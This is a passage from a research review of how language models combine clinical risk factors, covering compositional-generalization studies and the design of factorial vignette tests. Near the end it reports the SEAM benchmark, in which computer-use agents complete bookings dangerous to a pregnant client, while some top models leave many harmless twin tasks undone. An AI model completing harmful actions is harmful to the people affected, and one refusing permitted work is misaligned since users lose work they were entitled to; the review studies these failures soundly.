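Accuracy fell as findings accumulated within a case, but seven of the eight models still chose the correct diagnosis more often when the evidence came in steps than when they received it all at once. GPT-5.2, for example, got 69.6% right step by step and 61.3% with everything at once. This casts doubt on Mehandru and colleagues' suggestion that early mistakes carried over into later rankings. If that were the main problem, removing the steps should have helped. However, the step-by-step version also required the models to rate and rank the alternatives, which may have made them more careful. Accuracy may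 also have fallen within cases because later findings were harder to interpret. Either way, receiving information in steps isn't necessarily a handicap when someone else chooses the information.

### Asking questions and using the answers

In a real conversation, the model has to choose what to ask. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, tested this separately from the use of the answers. They took records of 4,041 emergency department visits and divided the facts into those a triage nurse could see at once, those the patient could report, and later events that stayed hidden. Eleven models each interviewed the same simulated patients for up to ten rounds. In a second experiment, the models all read the same finished conversations and assigned one of five levels of urgency. Five of the eleven show the pattern:

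| Model | Patient's facts obtained | Agreement on urgency (weighted kappa) | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.7% | 0.12 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 58.1% | 0.40 | 45% |

GLM obtained the most facts of the eleven models but was the worst at judging urgency. Gemma tied for the fewest facts but judged urgency about as well as GPT-5.6. A model that is good at gathering facts may therefore still use them poorly.

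Every model read the same conversations in the second experiment, so the differences in urgency ratings cannot be due to a model failing to ask for information. The models could still have overlooked facts in the text, combined them badly or misunderstood the scale. The correct answer was the urgency level recorded at the hospital, which reflects both the danger to the patient and the tests and treatments the patient is likely to need. Recorded levels can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32% of the recorded levels met that study's definition of mistriage.

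Of these studies, *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) best separates failures to ask for information from failures to combine it. It used simulated patients with one to four conditions, built by merging the findings of separate illnesses and adding one or two unrelated complaints. A model either read the full record or interviewed the patient with up to 20 questions, then listed every condition it diagnosed. The table shows how often two of the six models named exactly the right set of conditions on cases built from the DDXPlus dataset.

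| Conditions | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, interview | Gemini-3.8-Flash, full record | Gemini-3.8-Flash, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a single condition, Gemini did well when given the record but lost most of its accuracy when it had to interview the patient. GPT-5.6 lost little accuracy by interviewing, but it was usually wrong even when given the record. The record contained enough information, since a logistic regression recovered 79% to 99% of the sets from it, depending on the number of conditions.

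As with risk scores that need many inputs, some of the decline down the table is unavoidable. If GPT-5.6's 30% success rate applied independently to each condition, the model would get two right 9% of the time and three right 2.7% of the time, close to its actual results from the full record. The same calculation for Gemini gives 58% and 44%, far above its actual 23% and 4%. By this rough comparison, the combination of conditions caused extra trouble only for Gemini.

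A further experiment compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that chose the question that would most reduce uncertainty. The patients had breathing problems, and each patient with two diagnoses was matched to one with a single diagnosis and the same opening complaint. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree but learned less from each. When the same program made diagnoses from both sets of answers, it found the correct set of diagnoses less often from the answers GPT-5.6 had collected, which shows that GPT-5.6 failed to ask for information needed for the diagnosis.

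Kesmen and colleagues next gave GPT-5.6 the tree's answers, and then the full record. It still did worse than the program, which recovered most of the two-diagnosis sets from the full record. Better questions alone would not have fixed this, because GPT-5.6 also failed to combine the evidence. The experiment does not isolate the effect of forgetting. To do that, it would need to have GPT-5.6 diagnose the same patients from a plain list of the answers it had obtained itself.

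The way a consultation began strongly influenced the diagnosis. GPT-5.6 found the condition behind the opening symptoms about twice as often as the patient's other condition. A related test compared cases where two of the opening symptoms fitted only the first condition with cases where they fitted both. When they fitted both, GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of patients, up from 37%, but it named both conditions in only 32%, up from 27%. Making it continue to 20 questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. Kesmen and colleagues suggest that models follow one hypothesis at a time and treat evidence for one diagnosis as evidence against another.

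Asking a model to name conditions doesn't test how well it estimates risk, and cases made by merging the findings of separate illnesses give little opportunity to test whether one illness changes the effect of another. Still, missing a condition can distort a risk estimate. If a caller has a blood clot in her lung as well as a chest infection, a model that identifies only the infection will attribute her breathlessness to it and underestimate the danger, even if it has asked about every symptom and kept track of every answer.

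## What research on compositional generalization adds

A doctor who has never seen a feverish, breathless patient on steroid tablets can still recognise the danger, because she knows what each fact means and how such facts combine. Machine-learning researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts compositional generalization. They mostly test it with artificial commands, string puzzles and trivia, which let them control the combinations in the training data, but nobody knows which combinations of patient details were in a language model's training data.

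*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump, then walk three times. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on all kinds of commands with "walk", "run" and "look", but showed them "jump" only on its own. The best of these networks got 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words right, although anyone who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can easily work out "jump twice".

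Extra examples helped only gradually. With 8 different combined jump commands in the training data, the network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. These networks were small and of an older design than today's language models. The gap between 99.8% on a random sample of commands and 1.2% on unfamiliar combinations is still a warning for anyone who tests models on patient cases, because a random sample of cases contains mostly familiar kinds of combinations.

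### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models questions that required two facts, and found that knowing both facts did not ensure a correct answer to the combined question. They called this the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for this gap in newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). One of their tasks gives the title of a book and asks for the author's year of birth. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the model needs to identify John Boyne and then give his birth year, 1971. For four tasks with 100 questions each, the figures below show how often a model got the whole question wrong when it had got each step right separately.

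| Smaller or non-reasoning model | Gap | Larger or reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 72% | Llama 3, 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 74% | OLMo 2, 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |

Size and reasoning both helped, but neither closed the gap in these models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also translated the models' partly processed signals into words. When Llama 3 (3B) had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared midway through the processing. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director, even when the year was correct, and the model seemed to go straight from film to year. Tasks with a detectable middle step were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy, so here too a correct answer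 is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

### Failures when the model reliably knows each fact

A model may get a fact right once by luck, and its later mistakes can then look like a failure to combine facts even if it doesn't know the fact. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by counting a wrong answer to the main question as a failure to combine only if the model had passed two checks. It had to answer correctly and consistently about every fact across several wordings, and then answer each sub-question correctly when asked separately.

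The 390 questions concern the dates of historical events. In one, the model has to put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War in chronological order. The researchers call the number of facts in a question its depth.

At depth 2, Qwen3-8B failed on none of the 17 questions that passed the checks, while DeepHermes-3 failed on 9 of 19, or 47%. The two models were about equally accurate on the individual facts. Qwen3 was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, whereas DeepHermes was trained to imitate written reasoning. If the nine failures had been spread at random across both models' answers, all nine would have been DeepHermes's about once in 1,000 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few questions. But the two models were built on different base models,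 so the difference can't be attributed to the training method alone.

Yu and colleagues therefore trained a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same questions at depths 2 and 4.

| Extra training | Failures at depth 2 | Failures at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Imitating written reasoning | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 24.5% |

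In this fairer comparison, reinforcement learning beat imitating reasoning by 19 points at depth 2 and 52 points at depth 4. The benefit carried over poorly to longer questions. At depth 8, which this training did not include, the failure rate fell only from 81% to 74%. A larger training run that included depth 8 cut it to 36%.

Letting the model reason first also made a large difference. Qwen3-8B failed on 19% to 29% of the questions at depths 4 to 8 with its reasoning mode on, but its failure rate rose from 57% to 92% over the same depths with the mode off. These rates are somewhat too high, because 70 of the 251 failures the researchers reviewed came from formatting or scoring problems.

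In a vignette, the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall them. Yu and colleagues tried this as well, with puzzles about invented families, places and numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every sub-question correctly in 36 puzzles and still got 28 of the 36 main questions wrong. (That is 78%. The paper gives 88.9%, which does not match its own breakdown.)

Larger models can fail in a similar way. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) split 354 maths problems into intermediate steps and gave them to six models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every step separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given a list of the steps and all their answers. Excluding problems that a review flagged as grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

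Those percentages come from an unusual set of problems, which the researchers chose because a small model failed them as a whole but could solve them step by step. They also withheld the final step, which combines the others, because it would have revealed the answer. Some failures may therefore have occurred because that step was itself hard. Combining independent risk factors is much simpler, since it only requires adding their log likelihood ratios to the log-odds.

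### Training examples that let known parts recombine

A combination that is worded in a new way may still be equivalent to one the model has seen. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking the most frequent letter and then sorting, because sorting a single letter changes nothing. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences of such operations, showing them only the final results, and tested them on new sequences. The models got 4% right when no test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, and 70% right when every test sequence had one.

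Models that were also trained on the intermediate results were nearly perfect on new sequences of a familiar length, but they too did worse when operations appeared in positions that had been rare in training. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new.

By that standard, many clinical cases that look new are familiar. Fever during chemotherapy and fever during steroid treatment involve different drugs, but both suggest an infection in a person with weakened immunity. A model that has learned this pattern from one kind of patient can apply it to the other without having a general way to combine risks.

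Training a model on combinations of skills improves its performance on new combinations more than training it on each skill alone. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate worked solutions that applied three string functions in a row. The model then solved 4.8% of new four-function combinations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 14.8% when it used single functions and to 42.6% when it used three-function combinations. The researchers also tried leaving a third of the functions out of the reinforcement learning. Performance on longer combinations recovered when they added those functions back inside combinations, but not when they added them back individually.

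However, a fact may not need its own combined examples if it appears in the right form during training. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a small model on individual facts and on two-step questions that combined them, such as when Barack's wife was born. In the training data, 95% of the facts appeared both alone and in combined questions, and the other 5% appeared only alone. The model answered almost no combined questions about the 5% correctly. Venuto and Venuto then added a copy of every fact, with a placeholder that moved it to the position it would occupy as the second step of a question. Accuracy on the 5% rose to essentially 100%. The method failed if only the 5% got the new copies, and it failed for both groups if the training included no combined questions.

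These experiments suggest that a language model learns to combine risk factors better from material where they appear together, such as case reports, than from separate articles about each factor. Nobody has shown this for clinical risk, and the models in these experiments were far smaller and more specialised than the ones people ask about their symptoms.

There is also evidence that language models can represent new combinations well. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found that the internal signals of seven language models closely match a simple formula, which pairs each element with its position and adds up the pairs. By editing the signals for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could make a model behave as if it had read that the lawyer was clever. The formula also worked for pairings that weren't used to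 fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, though these were new only to the formula, not to the language model. A model that can track who is clever can presumably track which findings a patient has, but it may still give them the wrong weight in its answer.

### Letting a program divide the work

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, changed the harness, the software around a model that controls what text the model receives and what happens to its output. In their preferred design, the long input stays in a file, and the model writes a short program that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the results. Each copy then receives only a short, familiar kind of task, even if the whole task is longer than any in training.

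The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones. Without it, the model learned the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The strategy also carried over between subjects, for instance from finding documents with a similar writing style to finding similar maths problems.

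A harness could divide a long medical record in the same way, and a program could add up the evidence, as in the LEAP forecasting system. As with LEAP, facts that interact would have to stay in the same part.

### Chained steps and simultaneous risks

These tasks are only partly comparable to clinical risk, because most of them are chains in which each step needs the result of the one before. A model that names the wrong author cannot work out the right birth year. Risk factors act side by side, so a model that overlooks the steroid tablets of the caller with the cough can still estimate part of her risk from the other two factors. The history questions in *Composition Collapse* are closer to her case than most, because the model recalls several independent dates and then compares them.

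These tasks also have one exact answer. A model that swaps two events in a list of four gets the whole question wrong, whereas a risk estimate of 33% is nearly as good as 35.5%. We therefore can't tell from a 47% failure rate on history questions how far off a risk estimate would be. The difference matters less when the model has to choose an action, because the caller stays home for any estimate below the clinic's threshold.

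Unlike the word "twice", risk factors also have weights. Suppose a model correctly identifies the caller's three factors as warning signs but gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3. Even if it combines them perfectly, its estimate will be 14%, which is too low. The error would look like a failure to combine the factors, and testing only whether the model identifies fever as a warning sign would not reveal that the weights caused it.

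Interactions most clearly violate the premise that parts keep their meaning when combined. "Twice" does the same thing to every verb, so a learner who knows the parts and the rule has all the information needed to interpret a new command. Accumulation works the same way, since a likelihood ratio of 3 always adds the same amount to the log-odds. In an interaction, however, the meaning of one part depends on another. Someone could know everything about carbon dioxide readings in healthy people, and everything about asthma except its effect on breathing, and still be unable to work out what a reading of 46 means during an attack. A wrong answer there may reflect missing medical knowledge.

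A model that understands each risk factor may therefore still misjudge their combined effect. But the failure rates from compositional tasks don't carry over to risk judgments, and accuracy need not collapse as factors are added. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, which used weighted, simultaneous evidence and graded answers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined six independent reports almost exactly. Models can also work through simultaneous risks in sequence, writing down the odds after each factor. The results on reasoning time and intermediate steps suggest that this would help.

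In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, a study of real patient records, Basu (2026) sorted 301 questions from clinicians by depth, the number of reasoning steps each needed. The study shows how hard it is to measure the effect of depth in medicine.

| Model | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% correct | 17.6% correct |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% correct | 14.7% correct |
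| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% correct | 23.5% correct |

Extra reasoning did not significantly flatten the decline for Claude, the only model Basu tested this way. But the models got nearly two thirds of the one-step questions wrong, so they often couldn't do the individual steps that the longer questions required. Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters, although at least 93% of the multi-step questions were judged still answerable in an audit. Some four-step questions also asked for a summary of all of a patient's specialist consultations, and a model can easily omit something that is in the clinician's reference answer.

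### Rare combinations of common factors

Language models are trained on many descriptions of patients. A model that correctly sends the caller to a doctor may have a general way of combining risks, or it may be matching the call to familiar descriptions of infection in someone with weakened defences. Success on rare combinations of common factors would be better evidence of a general method, because the model would have learned what each factor means but couldn't rely on a memorised case.

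Rare combinations are plentiful. Twenty factors can form 1,140 sets of three. If each factor affects 5% of patients and they occur independently, only about one patient in 8,000 has all three factors in any particular set. The combination should also be new in the sense of Pruthi and colleagues, not a known syndrome described in other words. A model with a general method should estimate risk about as well for these patients as for patients with common combinations and the same true risk. A model that relies on familiar patterns should do worse on the rare combinations, perhaps by relying mainly on the strongest factor. Reliance on familiar patterns is one possible reason ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies better than the asthma attack.

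*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) seems to report the closest published test. Six models read short cases and decided whether a statement followed from the case, contradicted it or did neither. They got 25% of these questions right on average, but 92% of paired true-or-false questions about the medical knowledge involved. On cases that required considering a drug, its dose and the patient's illness together, they got only 4% right.

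That contrast is less clear than it looks. In one case, a woman with severe kidney disease takes a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, that is dangerous for her. The paired question states that her kidney disease makes the dose unsafe, so the model only has to confirm the combination, and its knowledge of the separate parts isn't tested. On the main question, one answer was "neutral" because metformin isn't known to protect the kidneys. This counted as an error, although it did not endorse the treatment. Random guessing among three labels would score 33%, so a score of 4% suggests that the models understood the labels differently from the researchers, at least in part.

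Another case comes closer to a rare combination. A 52-year-old man has had a blocked, crusty nose, tiredness and aching muscles for several months. Each complaint is common, but together they suggest granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels, and he needs urgent evaluation. The models averaged about 9% on the group of questions that includes this one. However, the three complaints are a recognised description of the disease, so a model could pass by remembering it. The group had only ten questions, and some asked about something else, such as whether a frequent but minor side effect is riskier than a rare heart attack. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

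Kesmen and colleagues also used unusual combinations, in merged patients with up to four illnesses at once, but the models had to name the illnesses, not estimate the danger. Neither study compared rare combinations with common ones at the same level of risk. No study that does so seems to have been published, but the relevant work is scattered across medicine and machine learning, so one could easily have been missed.

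## How to design a test that isolates a failure to combine risks

A model that underestimates a patient's danger may have combined the warning signs badly, but it may also have missed one, misjudged their strength or picked the wrong answer category. To separate these failures, a researcher needs cases that differ in one fact at a time, with a known risk for every combination. Existing factorial tests of medical answers, including the study of ChatGPT Health, mostly vary something other than the risk factors. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), for example, crossed the format of the conversation, the type of treatment and the slant of the question. The same design works with risk factors.

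### Eight versions of one patient

The TIMI score is a good source for a first test, because researchers fitted it to real outcomes and its items have similar weights. Suppose a 68-year-old man is in hospital with unstable angina and has a known 60% narrowing of a coronary artery. Those two facts give him 2 points and never change. Three others do (troponin is a blood marker of damage to the heart muscle):

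| Risk factor | Sentence when present | Sentence when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Severe angina | He has had two attacks of chest pain since yesterday. | He has had one attack of chest pain since yesterday. |
| ST shift | His ECG shows a clear ST shift. | His ECG shows no ST shift. |
| Raised markers | His troponin is above the normal range. | His troponin is within the normal range. |

Three factors that are each present or absent make eight versions of the case. By the TIMI event rates, the patient's 14-day risk is 8.3% with none of the three, 13.2% with any one, 19.9% with any two and 26.2% with all three. These rates are averages, so the risk for a particular pair may differ slightly. A judge who followed the strongest-factor rule would say 13.2% for all seven versions with at least one factor. The prompt should not mention TIMI, or the model might recite the published table.

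The vignettes need to state which factors are absent because zero points on a risk score means that someone checked and found nothing. If the vignette left out the troponin test, the correct estimate would be an average over both possible results, which is higher than 8.3%. But when every version contains the same number of facts, averaging can look just like adding, as with Slovic's brokers. The researcher therefore also needs a second set of eight vignettes, in which neutral filler of the same length, such as a sentence about how the patient travelled to the hospital, replaces each absent finding. The exact risks are unknown in this set, but each added warning sign should still raise the estimate.

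Small changes in wording can add or remove evidence. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 vignettes in a patient's words, a physician found that eight rewrites had changed the content or the urgency. Four had softened the urgent details, and two had weakened the link in time between the symptoms and the test results. Models are also poor at making one small change on request. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to alter exam questions just enough to make a different answer correct, and automated checks accepted only 228 of 900 attempts.

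Writing the sentences by hand and then testing them is safer. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) generated vignettes about post-traumatic stress from a diagram of causes and effects, then checked whether an outside probe could recover the diagram's links from the text (*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*). For the angina patient, a doctor who has not seen the plan should be able to read any version and say which of the three factors are present.

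The test should systematically vary the order and wording of the three findings. Three of the six possible orders are enough to put each finding once in each position. Each version should also be written in at least two styles, one like a doctor's note and one like a patient's own account. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that retelling the same cases in a patient's voice lowered the accuracy of 12 open models by about ten points, so results from clinical prose may not hold for people who describe their own symptoms.

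The rest of the prompt should stay constant. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of the required output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the tone. One combination lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 12.2 points more than the separate effects predicted. If such features differed between versions of a patient, the researcher could mistake an interaction between them for an interaction between the risk factors.

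### Checking the parts before the whole

A test of whether a model can combine risks is fair only if the model knows the pieces it has to combine. To check this, the researcher asks the model in separate conversations which facts in the vignette raise the patient's risk, what his risk would be with none of the three factors, and what it would be with each factor alone. *Composition Collapse* applied a similar check to its history questions.

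The model's answers about single factors provide a second standard for judging its combined estimates. Suppose a model estimates the patient's risk at 20% with none of the factors and 30% with any one of them. Both figures are far above the score's. They imply that each factor multiplies the odds by 1.71, so the model's estimates should be about 42% with two factors and 56% with three. If the model gives those answers, it has combined its own estimates correctly, and the error is in its starting point and its weights. If it still answers 30% with two or three factors, it has failed to combine them, whatever the true risk is.

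Giving a model the individual risk factors is a stronger check than asking about them, because a model can name a warning sign and still not use it. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) used this approach for image and video tasks in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*. They split each task into steps and gave the model correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the earlier steps. Correct answers removed 54% of the errors on reasoning tasks, so more than half of what looked like poor reasoning came from mistakes in earlier steps. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72% to 75% of the errors remained even with correct answers.

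For the angina patient, the same method has three stages:

1. The model gets only the vignette.
2. It also gets a list of the risk factors that are present.
3. It also gets the base rate and the likelihood ratio of each factor.

If the estimate becomes correct at stage 2, the model had overlooked something. If it becomes correct only at stage 3, the model lacked the weights. If it is still wrong, the model failed at either combining or calculating, and a program can tell which by doing the arithmetic on the model's own numbers, as in the recalculation of SCORE2. A control should supply a wrong list. Hu and colleagues found that supplying wrong answers to the earlier steps improved performance on reasoning tasks in 10 of 12 models, so a list may help partly by directing the model's attention.

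### A probability, a category and an action

For each version, the researcher asks three questions in separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. One question asks for the probability of death, a heart attack or an urgent procedure within 14 days, one for a risk category, and one for an action, such as moving the patient to a coronary care unit tonight. Comparing the answers shows whether a model that estimates the risk correctly still chooses the wrong category or action, as happened when requiring a letter as the answer changed the advice for the asthma patient.

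A correct probability does not determine the action by itself. The action also depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm. To minimise the expected cost, a doctor should act when the probability exceeds

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

A question about what to do has no single correct answer unless the prompt states how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary action. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold for acting is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the angina patient should move to the coronary unit with any one of the three factors. A ratio of 5 gives a threshold of 16.7%, which takes two factors to reach, and a ratio of 3 gives 25%, which takes all three. The clinic that arranges an urgent visit above 20% is implicitly using a ratio of 4.

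Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to re-examine the emergencies that ChatGPT Health had missed. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a triage decision. They then worked out which cost ratio best explained the decisions. They also repeated the decision query with stated cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

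The models ranked the patients very well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 0.99. When prompted to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without raising more false alarms. This suggests that much of the undertriage came from a high threshold for referral.

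The evidence for that has two weak points. First, all 64 emergencies in the main analysis are versions of the same four vignettes, so the near-perfect ranking depends on very few cases. On a larger set that included textbook emergencies and borderline cases, the areas under the curve were 0.88 to 0.94. Second, at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, so the threshold does not fully explain the missed emergencies. Yamin and colleagues could not test the product because the version in the original study is no longer available.

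Not every model adjusts its decisions to the costs stated in the prompt. GPT-5.4 did so closely, even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their decisions when the stated costs changed. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but by too little. A test that states a cost ratio should use at least two different ratios, to check whether the model's decisions change.

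### The interaction contrast depends on the scale

For two factors, the interaction contrast compares the effect of one factor when the other is present with its effect when the other is absent:

contrast = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

Y11 is the model's answer with both factors, Y10 and Y01 are its answers with one, and Y00 is its answer with neither. The contrast is Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00. Suppose the answers are 32%, 20%, 20% and 10%. In probabilities, the contrast is 32 − 20 − 20 + 10, or +2 percentage points. In log-odds, it is −0.754 + 1.386 + 1.386 − 2.197, or about −0.18. The signs differ because 32% is more than the 30% predicted by adding the separate increases, but less than the 36% predicted by multiplying the odds. The same happens with smoking and asbestos, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes a similar reversal in logistic regression.

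The researcher must therefore choose the scale before seeing the answers. Log-odds are the natural choice for testing accumulation because the correct contrast is zero whenever the factors are conditionally independent. The table shows two of the angina patient's factors on both scales, with the third factor absent.

| Rule | Neither | One factor | Both | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
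|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMI event rates | 8.3% | 13.2% | 19.9% | +1.8 | −0.03 |
| Adding the separate increases | 8.3% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 0 | −0.15 |
| Strongest factor | 8.3% | 13.2% | 13.2% | −4.9 | −0.52 |

These cases distinguish accumulation from the strongest-factor rule quite well, but barely distinguish it from adding percentages. Even with all three factors, adding percentages gives 23.0%, only 3.2 points below the event rate. To measure that difference, a researcher needs stronger factors or invented evidence with stated likelihood ratios.

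With three factors there is also a three-way contrast, which measures whether the interaction between two of them depends on the third:

Y111 − Y110 − Y101 − Y011 + Y100 + Y010 + Y001 − Y000

For the TIMI rates this is −2.2 points. Jadhav and colleagues used a simpler measure, which subtracts the baseline and the three separate effects from the full combination. It gives +3.2 points on the same rates because it also includes the interactions within each pair. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and if a paper reports only "the interaction", readers can't tell which measure it used.

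Two factors can get a higher estimate together than either does alone just because their separate effects add up, so a higher estimate isn't enough to infer an interaction. *LLM GerryMandering* applied this criterion to 150 synthetic datasets without any interactions, each divided into 738 groups of people. It wrongly flagged about 66 groups per dataset, while a test against the sum of the separate effects flagged 0.09.

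### What bounded scales, ceilings and categories do

Researchers often ask for a severity rating from 0 to 100 instead of a probability. Such a scale can make warning signs appear to interact even when the model only adds their weights. Suppose each warning sign adds exactly 1 to the model's internal danger score, J, and the rating is 100 / (1 + e^−J). This S-shaped curve flattens towards both ends, so an extra sign changes the rating less there than in the middle.

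| Starting J | No signs | One sign | Both signs | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 27 | 50 | +8 |
| 0 | 50 | 73 | 88 | −8 |

The weights are identical in both rows. The signs seem to reinforce each other below the middle of the scale and to weaken each other above it. *Two base rates, two weights* derives this reversal for any S-shaped scale of this kind, so if the contrast has the same direction in both halves of the scale, the curve alone cannot explain it. Domingue et al. (2022) warn more generally that a statistical model tends to produce false interactions when it does not match the outcome scale.

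A ceiling is worse because it destroys information. If a model sends all eight versions of a patient to the emergency department, we can't tell from its answers how it weighed the signs, and changing the formula afterwards can't recover that information. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test so easy that a quarter of test-takers got every question right, and no scoring method could separate them. The researcher has to choose cases in the middle of the range, or add protective facts until the recommendation changes and measure how much protective evidence was needed.

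When a test asks for risk categories, a model with correct estimates can appear to use either a shortcut or a conjunction rule. Suppose a model estimates the angina patient's risk perfectly. If "high risk" starts at 10%, the model will call him low risk with none of the factors and high risk with one, two or three, as if it used the strongest-factor rule. If "high risk" starts at 15%, it will call him low risk with any single factor and high risk with any two, as if the risk were high only when factors occurred together.

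If the categories are numbered, the measured interaction depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the four levels of triage urgency count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a patient is at level 2 with neither sign, level 3 with either one and level 4 with both. The contrast is 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0. If level 4, an emergency, counts as 6 instead, the contrast becomes +2. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) therefore advises against treating ordered categories as quantities. It is safer to report how often each version crosses a particular boundary and to base claims about interaction on the probabilities.

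### Controls and the explanations they remove

Comparing two versions of a case that differ in one fact shows whether the model responds to that fact at all. If its estimate for the angina patient stays the same when only the troponin result changes, the model is not using the result, even if its answer mentions it.

Each TIMI item earns one point, so a model that merely counted alarming sentences would rank all eight versions correctly. To rule this out, the researcher needs cases with the same number of warning signs but different total risks, which NEWS2 provides. A patient with three readings that each score 1 has a total of 3, while a patient with three that each score 2 has a total of 6, which calls for an urgent response. A model that only counts abnormal readings would treat the two patients alike.

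Irrelevant facts test whether the model reacts to extra text, but they are hard to choose. Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence about race and sex to 150 exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers changed. However, the sentence gave a default age of 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn, so some additions contradicted the case. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), adding concerns about safety at home changed 35% of one model's triage levels, nearly always towards more urgency. Those changes may be good judgement, because an unsafe home can be a reason to see someone sooner. A clinician should confirm that each filler fact is irrelevant, and the original version needs repeated runs too, so that ordinary variation does not count as an effect.

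Including protective factors tests whether the model can lower its risk estimate as well as raise it. A model that raises its estimate with every added medical detail would fail. Each protective factor must have a known effect on the risk, since a normal potassium result, for example, may sound reassuring but barely change it.

A harmless twin is a copy of a dangerous case with one fact changed to remove the danger. Without twins, a model that always recommends the hospital looks perfectly safe. None of the six models in *IyàwóBench* (2026), a test of fever triage in Nigerian clinics, sent home any of 100 patients who needed immediate referral. The paper acknowledges that the models could have judged these cases well or could simply refer everyone, and that only cases without danger could show which.

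*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes such twins for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each task, a fact about a person and a fact about an item are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, the agent has to book a session that uses a hot tub for a client who is pregnant and should avoid very warm water. In the twin, the water is cooler. In another version, the user states the danger in a sentence.

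Agents based on general-purpose open or lower-cost commercial models completed the dangerous booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs when they had to connect the facts themselves, and in 1.1% to 22.0% when the user stated the danger. They also completed at least 91.8% of the harmless twins, so they could do the task and weren't refusing everything. The top proprietary models completed the dangerous booking in 3.6% of runs or fewer, but three of the five configurations also left at least a third of the harmless twins undone, so good judgement alone doesn't explain their low rates.

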